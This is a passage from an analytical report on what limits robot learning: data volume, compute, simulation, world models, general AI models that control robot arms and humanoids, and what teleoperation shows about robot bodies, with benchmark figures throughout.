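Xiaomi concludes that data volume is the main bottleneck because prediction errors differed less between network sizes than between amounts of data. The success rates don't clearly support this. Increasing the data from about 2,500 to 20,000 hours raised success from 53% to 75%, or about 7 points per doubling, while enlarging the network from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters added about 9 points per doubling. The last doubling of data added 6 points, and the last doubling of parameters added 4. These differences are small, so Xiaomi's robots seem to have benefited about equally from more data and larger networks.

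These findings are compatible with Generalist's. Its dataset was more than 13 times as large as the one in Xiaomi's comparison, and a network large enough for 20,000 hours of data may be too small for 270,000. If so, the best network size depends on how much data a company has, and compute matters more as the data grows.

Yu and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes. They combined existing vision-language models with a smaller network that generates movements, and trained only the smaller network on robot demonstrations. The table gives success rates in simulation. The models in the first three columns come from the same family.

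| Test | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, 5 demonstrations per task | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 50 demonstrations | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Longer tasks, 5 demonstrations | 24.0% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| Longer tasks, 50 demonstrations | 82.4% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 86.8% |
| Altered objects or surroundings | 23.3% | 31.3% | 30.1% | 45.1% |

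The largest model helped most when demonstrations were scarce or the surroundings changed. With ten demonstrations of each LIBERO-Goal task, it succeeded 87.8% of the time, slightly more often than the smallest model did with 50. But every model in that comparison was trained for 5,000 steps, which was too few for the smallest. With five demonstrations, training the smallest for 40,000 steps shrinks the gap between them from 38 percentage points to about 8. Much of the largest model's advantage therefore came from learning in fewer steps, and training the smallest for longer could have achieved the same gain.

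It is also unclear whether size explains the rest. In simulated kitchens, all the models from 2 to 32 billion parameters succeeded between 43% and 46% of the time after 100 demonstrations per task, while the DeepSeek model reached 54.9%. When objects or surroundings changed, a 32-billion-parameter model from a second family did worse than the 2-billion-parameter model from the same family. If size alone mattered, the sixteenfold increase should have made some difference. The DeepSeek model was trained differently and received more tokens for each set of images, and either difference could explain part of its lead.

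On a physical robot, the policies had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. Yu and colleagues trained them on 171 demonstrations of the full task and 132 of the insertion alone, holding back a few of these for checking.

| Policy built around | Success in familiar positions | Success in new positions | Typical (median) time to insert the plug |
|---|---|---|---|
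| 2-billion-parameter model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 85.9 seconds |
| π0.5's smaller model, already trained on robot data | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81.2 seconds |
| 552-billion-parameter model | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58.1 seconds |

If the first and last policies were equally good, a difference as large as 4 versus 9 successes would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers trained each policy only once, and several of them work for Galbot, which sells robots. The most informative comparison is with π0.5, a smaller model that had earlier robot training and succeeded almost as often as the huge one. This suggests that robot data and a better general model can partly replace each other.

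The experiment also shows why prediction errors can mislead. The 2-billion and 552-billion-parameter policies had almost identical errors on demonstrations they hadn't seen, 0.0095 and 0.0094, yet one plugged in the charger more than twice as often. A small difference in the last millimetre barely changes the average error but can determine whether the plug goes in. Generalist's comparison of network sizes may therefore understate or overstate how much size affects a robot's work.

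### If data became plentiful

Epoch AI suggests that if the data shortage and hardware constraints eased, developers could use their spare compute, which it calls a compute overhang, and robots could improve quickly. A company that lacked only data could start a much larger training run as soon as it had the data, without waiting for new chips.

Suppose a laboratory had a million hours of varied recordings and a network with 50 billion parameters. At 212 tokens per second of recording, as before, one training pass through the data would take about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, 500 times as much as in the earlier example. Ten thousand of the chips assumed above could do it in 16 hours. Even ten passes would take less than a week and cost under $5 million.

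Generalist's figures from 2025 also suggest that computing power can keep up with data collection. The company said its systems could take in 6.85 years of recordings in a day of training, while it collected a little over a year's worth each week. One pass through a week's new recordings would take about four hours, leaving most of the week for the additional passes and many experiments that training requires.

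The data would have to be useful as well as plentiful. Nvidia and Dyna Robotics already report about a million hours each, but these are recordings of people, without motor commands and mostly without force measurements. If only total hours mattered, training runs should have grown enormously in 2026. Epoch AI's list of robot models doesn't show whether they did, because it ends in June 2025, before those collections were announced. Larger collections don't necessarily require enormous runs, since one pass through Generalist's half a million hours with a 7-billion-parameter network would take only about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

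A new count would also need to separate the compute used for robot training from the compute inherited from existing models. Under Epoch AI's rule, the policy that Yu and colleagues built inherits the training compute of the parts it uses from a DeepSeek model, which they did not train. Researchers have also let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control robots directly, and counting it as a robot model would close the gap by definition. Yu and colleagues say that in those tests it manipulated objects usefully, but its decisions were slow and costly. Generalist AI says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings, so GEN-1's training compute would better measure how much compute developers can use on physical experience.

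Robots would also have to keep improving at scales far beyond those in today's experiments. Generalist expects each new generation of its models to master more complex tasks, as happened with language models. But Sartor and Thompson's fitted curves have a floor that more resources don't lower, and missing touch sensors or weak fingers could set that floor for a robot. If so, a large training run would reach it quickly, and the unused compute would help much less than its size suggests.

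The data and the unused computers may also belong to different companies. Xiaomi had more than 100,000 hours of recordings, but its compute budget limited its comparison of different amounts of data to about 20,000 hours. For a company in that position, compute is already scarce, at least for experiments. Unused computers elsewhere would help it only if it could rent enough chips or share its recordings with a company that has them.

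## Whether computing power can replace robot data

Most robot developers can rent chips far more easily than they can record robots at work, so many try to make up for missing recordings with computing power. They still need information from another source. Physics simulators use the equations of motion, world models use ordinary video, and general AI models use text and images. Each source can replace robot recordings only if it contains the information the robot needs for the task.

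### Practice in a simulator

A physics simulator calculates, in tiny time steps, how motors, gravity and the ground move each part of a virtual copy of the robot. A policy controls the virtual motors. The training program awards points for staying upright and moving forward, and adjusts the policy to score more.

Figure used simulation to teach its Figure 02 robot to walk. According to Understanding AI, engineers built a digital copy of the robot, let the copy try to walk millions of times and then installed the resulting policy on the physical robot, which could walk too. Figure says it gathered years of simulated experience in a few hours.

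If an hour of simulation were as useful as an hour of real experience, simulation would soon close the data gap. The balance controller in Figure's newer robots was trained in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Even if each ran no faster than real time, together they would produce Goldberg's 100,000 years of experience in about six months.

But a virtual robot never behaves exactly like the physical one. The real motors may be slightly weaker or the real floor more slippery, and a policy that relied on the simulated values will perform worse. Engineers call this loss the sim-to-real gap. They reduce it by randomising the physics, giving each virtual robot slightly different friction, weight, motor strength and ground. Training then has to produce a way of walking that works across the whole range, which should also work on a real floor within that range.

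Randomisation can make a policy very robust. After the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated training, a policy from Skild kept controlling a four-legged robot even when engineers sawed its legs in half. Almost every company that makes humanoids now uses simulated practice to teach them to walk. Tests on physical robots still turn up conditions that developers hadn't thought of. A robot from Fauna Robotics coped with almost every surface until it tripped on a textured carpet with extremely high friction, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. Developers therefore need to test walking on physical robots, but they need hardly any recordings from physical robots to teach it.

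### The 100-metre record

The winning time of 8.64 seconds in Beijing ended a week of rapid improvement. A robot had run 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on 22 August 2026, and the record fell to 8.86 three days later, according to CNA's *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games*. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Robot Sets New 100m Record, Beats Usain Bolt's Time* (2026) attributes both times to Tiangong Ultra. In 2022 the record for a two-legged robot was 24.73 seconds. Cassie, the robot that set it, had no cameras, and a person had to steer it (The Verge's *Bipedal robot sets 100 meter record*).

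CNA's report doesn't mention how the developers trained the Beijing robot, so it is unclear how much simulation contributed to this progress. They probably used it, since nearly everyone does for walking. Cassie also ran with a learned policy, and the roboticist Jonathan Hurst said at the time that such policies were outperforming other control methods (TweakTown's *Running robot sets new Guinness World Record for the 100-meter dash*). The body must have improved as well. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at UCLA, told CNA that higher speeds make much greater demands on a robot's actuators and mechanical strength.

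A running track also suits simulation unusually well. It is flat, nothing on it moves, and the robot touches only the ground. The Beijing robot fell after hitting the padded barrier at the finish. Cassie's developers had also found starting and stopping harder than running. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, Hindustan Times reports. A robot can perform a practised routine superbly but fail when it meets a kerb, a wall or a small child that the simulation didn't include.

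### Why contact is hard to simulate

Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. A virtual robot that moves its legs at random will sometimes stay up a little longer than usual, but one that moves its arm at random will probably never hammer in a nail. Developers can award points for smaller steps, such as touching the hammer and then lifting it. But they have to design new rewards for each task, and the robot may still learn a poor technique.

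In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a simulated robot couldn't learn to use a hammer when researchers rewarded only overall success. With rewards for smaller steps, it learned in 50 hours of training but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and had better technique, so the longer training didn't fully make up for the lack of demonstrations.

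The awkward grip would probably have failed on a physical robot, because the simulator didn't model friction accurately. Even a small error in friction can make a robot drop an object. For example, a full paper cup might weigh 400 grams, like the object in Johansson and Westling's experiment. If the simulator uses a coefficient of friction of 0.5, each finger has to press with 3.9 newtons, so a policy that presses with 4.2 newtons never drops the cup in simulation. If the real coefficient is 0.4, each finger has to press with 4.9 newtons, so the same policy drops the real cup every time.

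Randomising the friction solves only part of this problem. If the coefficient varies from 0.4 to 1.0 and the robot can't sense slipping, it must press every cup with at least 4.9 newtons to be sure of holding it. That is two and a half times the force the least slippery cup needs, and it may crush the paper. Such errors matter less in walking because a robot whose foot slips a little can often correct itself on the next step.

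Soft materials are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a shirt can crumple in countless ways. A simulator has to track thousands of points on the cloth and calculate how the layers rub against each other. If it gets the stiffness wrong, the simulated sleeve ends up in a different place from the real one.

Simulated images also haven't reached the quality of real camera images, as NVIDIA acknowledges in *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*. Developers can rebuild a real room from photographs, but each scene can take more than an hour to set up.

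### Manipulation that did transfer

The best-known counterexample is from 2019, when OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. OpenAI varied the simulated physics at random, over a wider range as the policy improved. The policy worked on a physical hand, so simulation can teach complicated finger movements. But training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice with a single object, and the hand solved the hardest scrambles in only 20% of attempts.

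A more recent project at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle varied the surroundings much more. Its researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation in 94,200 virtual environments, and also varied which cameras the robot had. By comparison, Black and colleagues had recordings from only 104 physical locations when they found that more locations improve a policy. Since variety seems to matter more than hours, simulation's ability to supply it is a large advantage. Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the project, told Understanding AI that his group was betting on this variety to overcome the sim-to-real gap.

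The policy then did several jobs on a physical robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. However, the researchers deliberately used only rigid and hinged objects, which simulators handle well. They left insertion, cloth, rope, food and liquids for future work, which make up much of what a household robot would have to handle. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed are less optimistic about simulation than Krishna, but Pathak, whose company Skild relies heavily on it, agrees with him.

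Nvidia also uses simulation to multiply human demonstrations. The primer *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes the process for GR00T, Nvidia's family of policies for humanoid robots. A person wearing a headset guides a humanoid's hands through a task. Software then produces variations of the movements in a simulator and discards those that fail. A Cosmos video model can make the simulated images look more realistic. The primer calls this trading compute for synthetic data and notes that a physical robot can supply at most 24 hours of data a day.

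Such a system could turn one demonstration of stacking cups into a thousand by varying the lighting and where the cups are. None of them would show how to fold a shirt. Simulation can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations each task needs, but someone still has to provide a few for every new kind of skill.

### Learning from predicted video

A world model learns from recordings how scenes change, so developers don't have to write equations for how cloth or water moves. It takes recent camera images and an instruction or a movement, and predicts what the camera will show next. Developers can use it to generate videos of tasks that nobody recorded, then train a policy on them. They can also let a policy practise inside the predicted world, or use the world model to control the robot directly.

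Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe a policy from Nvidia called DreamZero that controls a robot by predicting video. It predicts the next moments of video together with the movements that would produce them. The two predictions are related as follows:

probability of the video and movements = probability of the video × probability of the movements, given the video

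The first part is what should happen in the scene, for example that a shoelace comes undone. Internet video contains a lot of information about this. The second part is which joint movements would make this particular robot produce that result, and a network has to learn this from robot recordings. DreamZero uses one network for both parts, and Ye and colleagues expected this to keep the movements consistent with the video.

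DreamZero refines random noise into a short video and a batch of 48 movements, which lasts 1.6 seconds on a two-armed robot. After the robot moves, new camera images replace the predicted ones, so a small error in one prediction doesn't grow in the next.

The researchers started from Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation with a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, recorded in 22 places such as homes, shops and offices. They wanted varied, useful work, so operators didn't repeat the same task over and over, and each recording contains about 42 small steps.

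For comparison, the researchers trained two vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, on the same recordings. Both had already been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. The researchers also trained DreamZero on an open dataset for a single Franka arm. For each measure, the table gives the better of the two vision-language-action models' scores.

| Test | DreamZero | Better of the two other models |
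|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks with new objects in new places | 62.2% of the task | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 39.5% of the task | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 49% of the task | 33% |
| Franka arm, new tasks completed in full | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Most of these scores give credit for partly finished tasks, and the last row shows how much difference that makes. In 40 trials of new tasks on the Franka arm, DreamZero finished nine and GR00T N1.6 finished five, a difference that could easily be luck. The AgiBot results are more convincing because DreamZero did better on both familiar and new tasks, with 80 trials of each.

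Versions of the vision-language-action models that had no earlier robot training scored close to zero on the AgiBot. In this test, starting from a video model helped more than training on thousands of hours of robot recordings. All the models trained for the same number of steps, with the same number of examples per step. But DreamZero's network is several times larger than π0.5's, so each step took more computation, and its size may partly explain its success.

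Ye and colleagues found that DreamZero predicted better videos and controlled the robot better with a 14-billion-parameter video model than with a 5-billion-parameter one. They also found that most of its failures began with a mistake in the predicted video, which the robot then followed closely. Developers could fix many of these mistakes with a better video model, which takes more computation and more video but no extra robot data. These findings are some of the best evidence that computing power can replace robot data.

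Contact is again the limit, because even a perfectly predicted video doesn't show how hard the fingers press. When the researchers trained all the models further on 33 hours of shirt folding, DreamZero did only about as well as the others. They suggest that future models could also predict touch and force, but those models would need recordings of both to learn from.

DreamZero also moves some of the computing from training to use. With ordinary software, it took 5.7 seconds to produce each batch of movements. The researchers cut this to 0.15 seconds, but they used Nvidia's GB200 data-centre chips, which a humanoid can't carry. A company that uses this method to reduce the number of recordings it needs may have to run its robots from a server.

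DreamZero needed 500 hours of data to learn to control its first robot, but it adapted to a different robot, called YAM, after 30 minutes of recordings of that robot. In another test, 12 minutes of video of people or 20 minutes of video of another robot improved its performance on new tasks by more than 42% relative to its earlier score.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) used even less robot data: 62 hours of recordings, after training on more than a million hours of internet video. It predicts a compressed summary of the scene instead of a full image. To choose a movement, it predicts the results of many candidates and picks the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in a new place. These were short tasks with a gripper, so they are weak evidence about longer chores.

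Hindustan Times notes that world models struggle to simulate situations outside their training data, and that someone eventually has to collect the missing information. If no recording shows a wet glass slipping out of a soft gripper, a larger network can only extrapolate how it slips. A policy trained on such extrapolations may learn the wrong grip, just as it would in a simulator with the wrong friction.

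### How a language model moves an arm

General AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude learn mostly from text and images. To control a robot, such a model receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs text. The text may be a gripper position, a short program, or an instruction for a policy that already controls the robot. If it is a gripper position, ordinary software calculates the joint angles.

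Such systems have used varying amounts of robot data. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model only to divide a job into steps, such as fetching a rag before cleaning up a spill, while other software moved the robot. A year later, Google made RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, by further training a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three commands a second.

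General models without this extra training did badly until recently. In 2025 Andon Labs tested six of them as the brain of a small wheeled robot, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson concluded that they "are not ready to be robots" (DIGITIMES).

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Hindustan Times reported that Astra can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm. The claim comes from a post on X by Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI. He gave Astra an arm, some brushes and a picture to copy, and the painting was very good after five iterations. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) puts the arm's price at about $150 and reports that Astra planned where to begin and checked its progress through a camera.

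The painting is impressive for a model without special robot training, but it is a single demonstration by an employee of the company that sells the model. Painting is also easy to get roughly right, because a brushstroke two millimetres out of place still looks like part of a bridge. The same error would stop a robot from putting a key into a lock.

### Controlled tests

The best test from before Astra's release is Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), in which general models directly controlled a simulated arm on a set of kitchen tasks. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, even though the researchers paused the simulation while each model decided what to do. MolmoAct, a specialised vision-language-action model, scored 86% on the same tasks, according to Understanding Robots.

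Part of the difficulty was finding the object's exact position. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that they could place on the camera image to identify an object and measure its distance. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%. The model's first score evidently understated its ability to work out what to do, because it couldn't measure the scene well enough to do it.

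Legged robots were much harder to control. None of the models got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Controlling its balance in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models made at most 0.4.

Astra did far better with an arm. Robocurve, an independent company that evaluates robots, had general models put a block into a bowl. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%, or 19 of 20 attempts according to Huxiu. With so few attempts, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%, but even 75% is far above 5%. Huxiu also reports that Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts. The puzzle piece has to line up exactly and needs a controlled push, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl.

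Astra also beat conventional robot software in a test by the data company Toloka. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that Astra succeeded 90% of the time and the conventional software 30% on a task that required choosing the right object with a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier task when it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements based on text descriptions. How a model is connected to the robot can therefore matter as much as the model itself.

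The broadest test so far, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), had general models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only its notes and programs. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, which the models had failed to do in Anthropic's tests.

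Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. With partial credit, it scored 71.0 out of 100, while the original Astra scored 46.1. All nine models got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus.

None of the models put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. The robot could get a box onto a shelf only by pressing it between its palms, never by gripping it with its fingers. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had information that it was fragile. The simulator may have caused some of these failures, since errors in simulated friction distort tests as well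 as training. Still, the pattern matches the physical tests, where Astra could put a block in a bowl but seldom fitted the puzzle piece.

### Could general models overtake specialist ones?

The Substack writer ameliakmichael argues that progress in robotics could suddenly speed up if general models become good enough. These models might control robots directly or generate instructions for smaller policies. They might also help researchers build realistic simulators, infer movements from existing video or invent better training methods. None of this would necessarily require much new robot data, so forecasts based on how fast companies collect recordings could be far too slow.

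Results from autumn 2026 support part of this argument. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot policies by their results on several benchmarks, and general models now hold the top two places. The best policy's score rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. The score is based on the odds that one policy beats another, so a ninefold rise doesn't mean robots can do nine times as many tasks. The best policy now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25%.

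Playground predicts that if the pace holds, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with physical robots within a year. Three months is a short period on which to base such a forecast, and Playground sells evaluations of robot models. But it also found rapid progress on precision tasks, where the best policy had not measurably improved in the previous year. That weakens the case that precision is a permanent limit of general models.

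Rankings also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Astra briefly came first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. Understanding Robots found that Astra struggled to insert tubes into a rack but excelled at tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths, so adding a few more precision tasks could have put one of them first.

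These strengths suggest that a general model could decide what to do while a smaller policy carries it out. Epoch AI expects general models to play a growing role in working out what a job requires and tracking progress. Figure already uses OpenAI's models for this, and Musk has described a similar role for Grok in Tesla's Optimus. The smaller policy would still need training data.

General models are also still too slow and expensive to replace specialised ones. Claude Opus 5 once took seven minutes to uncover a bowl and put a block in it, while a specialised model took seven seconds. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra won't take over robotics, because it is slow and can't react to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run inside a robot. But Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually both reason and move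 well.

Better software can reduce the delay. Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright, first with simple controls and then with new ones that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the simple controls and in all 10 with the new ones. The typical time fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. These gains required no new model or robot training data.

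Slow general models could still be useful if their successful attempts became training data for small, fast policies. At Robocurve's improved rate, an arm that worked 20 hours a day would make 300 attempts and cost about $3,800 in computing. A person who operated the arm remotely for the same 20 hours at $10 an hour would cost $200 and probably complete more attempts. The computing cost would have to fall about nineteenfold just to match those wages. That could happen soon, since one software change had already cut the cost nearly thirteenfold.

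General models may be useful sooner for building simulators. Huxiu reports that Lingxiao Guo gave Astra camera footage and movement data from a physical robot's demonstrations. Astra calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene and estimated its physical properties to produce a simulation in which a virtual robot could repeat the movements. Once a general model has built a scene, thousands of virtual robots can practise in it without waiting for the model. But Guo still had to supply recordings from a physical robot, and a camera can't measure how slippery a cup is or how stiff a shirt is until something touches it.

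## What human operators and added sensors show about robot bodies

In 2008 an engineer remotely controlled every movement of a robot as it swept a floor, dusted cabinets, unloaded a dishwasher and opened a beer for a man on a couch. The Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel later played a video of this in a speech to argue that robot bodies were already nimble enough for such work and only the software was missing, according to Gulf News' *Researchers quit Musk for robotics start-up*.

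His argument is a swap test, in which a person takes the place of the policy while the body stays the same.

### Housework by remote control

The robot in the clip was probably PR1, a prototype from Stanford. Its designers decided how strong it should be by looking at household objects such as a frying pan, a doorknob and a jug of milk, according to Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics*. Springs supported the weight of the arms, much as they do for a garage door, so small motors could move the arms. Each arm could hold about 12 pounds (5.4 kilograms) but was gentle enough to tap someone on the shoulder. The prototype cost $50,000, and people controlled it remotely.

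The videos that Stanford lists in *The making of PR1 (aka "Rosie")* also show the robot cleaning up a room and feeding someone. They are weak evidence of how reliably it could do these jobs, because an operator with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have a 65% chance of getting at least one good video in ten attempts. The robotics site Hizook complained that it had never received a satisfactory answer about how much PR1 did by itself.

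In 2024 students at Stanford showed a longer list of chores with Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels with simple grippers. Under remote control it vacuumed, made coffee, emptied a dishwasher, washed and folded laundry, made a bed and cooked a meal. Its parts cost about $30,000, a third of which paid for the operator's controls and a laptop. Rivière and Denain note that it was at least five times slower than a person at using a lift. Tesla's Optimus robots, which served drinks, support the same inference, but again there is no published count of failures.

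Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, bases his company's strategy on this argument. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he says robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago "if teleoperated", so the field has always been short of intelligence. He accepts that hands have improved a lot, but thinks even simple grippers could have chopped vegetables with a good enough policy. Abbeel made the same case in *AI Offers Versatile General Robots on Horizon, Says Robotics Visionary* (Martin, 2021). Both men have founded robot software companies, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

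### What the operator adds

When an operator succeeds at a task, this shows that the robot's body is good enough for a controller as capable as a person, but a weaker controller may need a more capable body. An operator who sees a cup tilt knows roughly how heavy it is, guesses that the grip is too low and tries again from the other side. People can also make up for numb fingers by watching their hands, and they can do the same for a robot that has no touch sensors.

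Suppose a human operator controlling a robot succeeds at a task 95% of the time, while the robot's own policy succeeds 50% of the time. The gap shows that better control would help, but adding a touch sensor might raise the policy's success rate to 80% for less money than the extra training would cost. If better hardware can partly replace training, a body can be good enough for a human operator and still be the cheapest thing to improve.

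An operator's failure is also weaker evidence than a success, because the fault may lie in the controls and not the body. In a footnote to *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson recalls working on a robot that had a hand with 22 independent movements on one arm and a large two-finger gripper on the other. Although the hand was more capable, he found it so hard to control that he used the gripper for most remote work.

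A single success also doesn't show how durable a robot is. A human operator can show that a robot's finger can button a shirt, but not that the finger will still work after 100,000 shirts.

### How much the controls slow people down

Operators are often slow at tasks they can do easily by hand. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moved an instrument for eye surgery both by hand and by remote control. By their fourth attempt they typically took 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds remotely. The instrument travelled a shorter distance under remote control (63 millimetres compared with 79), but its tip moved at a quarter of the speed, and people broke the task into 58 separate movements instead of 16 or 17. The difference in time shrank with practice, but the difference in tip speed did not detectably change.

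A policy that copies such an operator also copies the pauses, so some of the slowness that looks like a fault in the policy or the motors may come from the demonstrations.

The type of controls makes a large difference. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compared four ways of operating a two-armed robot, including a new system in which software assists the operator. The table gives average times in seconds for successful attempts.

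| Task | New assisted system | FACTR controls | GELLO controls | Virtual-reality controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 157 | 198 | 179 | 234 |
| Handing over a cup | 60 | 77 | 89 | 98 |
| Scooping salt | 37 | 46 | 58 | 67 |

Tasks took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long with the slowest controls as with the fastest. For comparison, people who did four of the tasks directly never failed and took about 7 seconds to pick up a pen.

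Operators in *DEX-Mouse* (2026) succeeded more often and worked faster with a robot hand in an attached set-up, which kept its workspace aligned with their own, than when they controlled it remotely. The researchers think that remote operators lose time converting their own movements into the robot's position, especially when fitting a peg into a hole.

When operators demonstrate a task with poor controls, the resulting policy can fail in ways that look like the body's fault. *Scalable, Intuitive, Mixed Reality-Based Semi-Autonomous Robotic Telemanipulation* (2026) tested how well a two-armed robot could fit a peg into a hole, using policies trained on demonstrations from three control modes. Excluding attempts in which the robot failed to grasp the parts, the policies succeeded 88%, 74% and 6% of the time. The researchers credit the two better results to semi-autonomous control, in which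 software handles part of the movement, though the worst policy may also have had too few demonstrations. An engineer who saw only that policy could easily have concluded that the arms were too imprecise.

### Surgery without much touch

Surgeons have operated through robots for more than two decades, mostly with little or no ability to feel what the instruments touch. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) had 12 novices and 6 surgeons transfer small rings in a training exercise. They used hand-held surgical instruments, a remotely controlled humanoid, and a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot.

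| Group and measure | Hand-held instruments | Humanoid | da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, time | 75 seconds | 89 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Novices, error score | 7.9 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Surgeons, time | 42 seconds | 46 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Surgeons, error score | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Both groups averaged lower error scores with either robot than with the hand-held instruments. The extra time taken with the humanoid could easily be due to chance. Surgeons did about as well with a general-purpose body as with tools designed for the job.

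The comparison favors robots more than one with bare hands would, because surgical instruments also dull the sense of touch. And moving rings is much more predictable than separating soft tissue. Still, novices were much faster with the da Vinci than with hand-held instruments, so the long delays in the eye-surgery test can't be an unavoidable result of working through a machine.

### When software beats the operator

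Human operators' results can understate what a robot's body can do, because software sometimes controls the same robot better. In early 2020 a surgical resident, Danyal Fer, moved blocks between pegs with a da Vinci robot significantly faster than an automated system did in the same test, according to *Applying Depth-Sensing to Automated Surgical Manipulation with a da Vinci Robot* (2020). By December, *Automating Surgical Peg Transfer* (2020) reported a system that used deep learning to calibrate the robot's movements. In the hardest version of the task, passing each block from one arm to the other, neither the surgeon nor the software failed in 120 trials. The surgeon averaged 7.9 seconds a block and the software 6.0. The software was slightly slower than the surgeon in the one-armed version.

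Learned policies have since done this with less predictable tasks. *RL-100* (2025) describes policies that improved through reinforcement learning on physical robots. Across eight tasks, including work with soft objects and precise assembly, they succeeded more often than human operators and finished sooner. The gains were especially large when the robot had to make fast corrections or fit parts into narrow gaps, where a remote operator's delays do the most harm. A robot body can therefore do at least as much as a human operator achieves with it, and training can improve on that.

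For now, people usually do better than policies that haven't had such practice. *SAPS* (2026) combined an operator's commands with those of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on the same robot, which had to move a marker off a plate, close a drawer and open a cabinet door. The policy alone was brittle. With human corrections, the robot worked faster and succeeded 93% or 98% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the commands. Since the arm, gripper and cameras didn't change, nearly all of the earlier failures must have come from the policy.

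*JOIN* (2026) found that an expert in full control of a two-armed robot was faster than every more automated method on all four tasks, though each combination of task and method had only five trials. The tasks were mostly simple, so they provide little evidence about whether the same grippers could manage a shirt button.

### Holson's Robot Olympics

Benjie Holson, the roboticist who expected robots to need force sensors to use a key, set harder tasks. A 2025 competition in which humanoids boxed and ran had disappointed him, because he thought people would rather have robots do their chores. He filmed himself doing everyday tasks in a silver suit and offered medals to the first robots that could match him.

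| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob | Push open a self-closing door with a lever | Pull open a self-closing door with a lever |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Fix a dress shirt's sleeve, hang the shirt and fasten a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Find the right key on a ring and unlock a door |
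| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

The robot had to work autonomously and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. The rules allowed wheels but excluded machines built for a single job.

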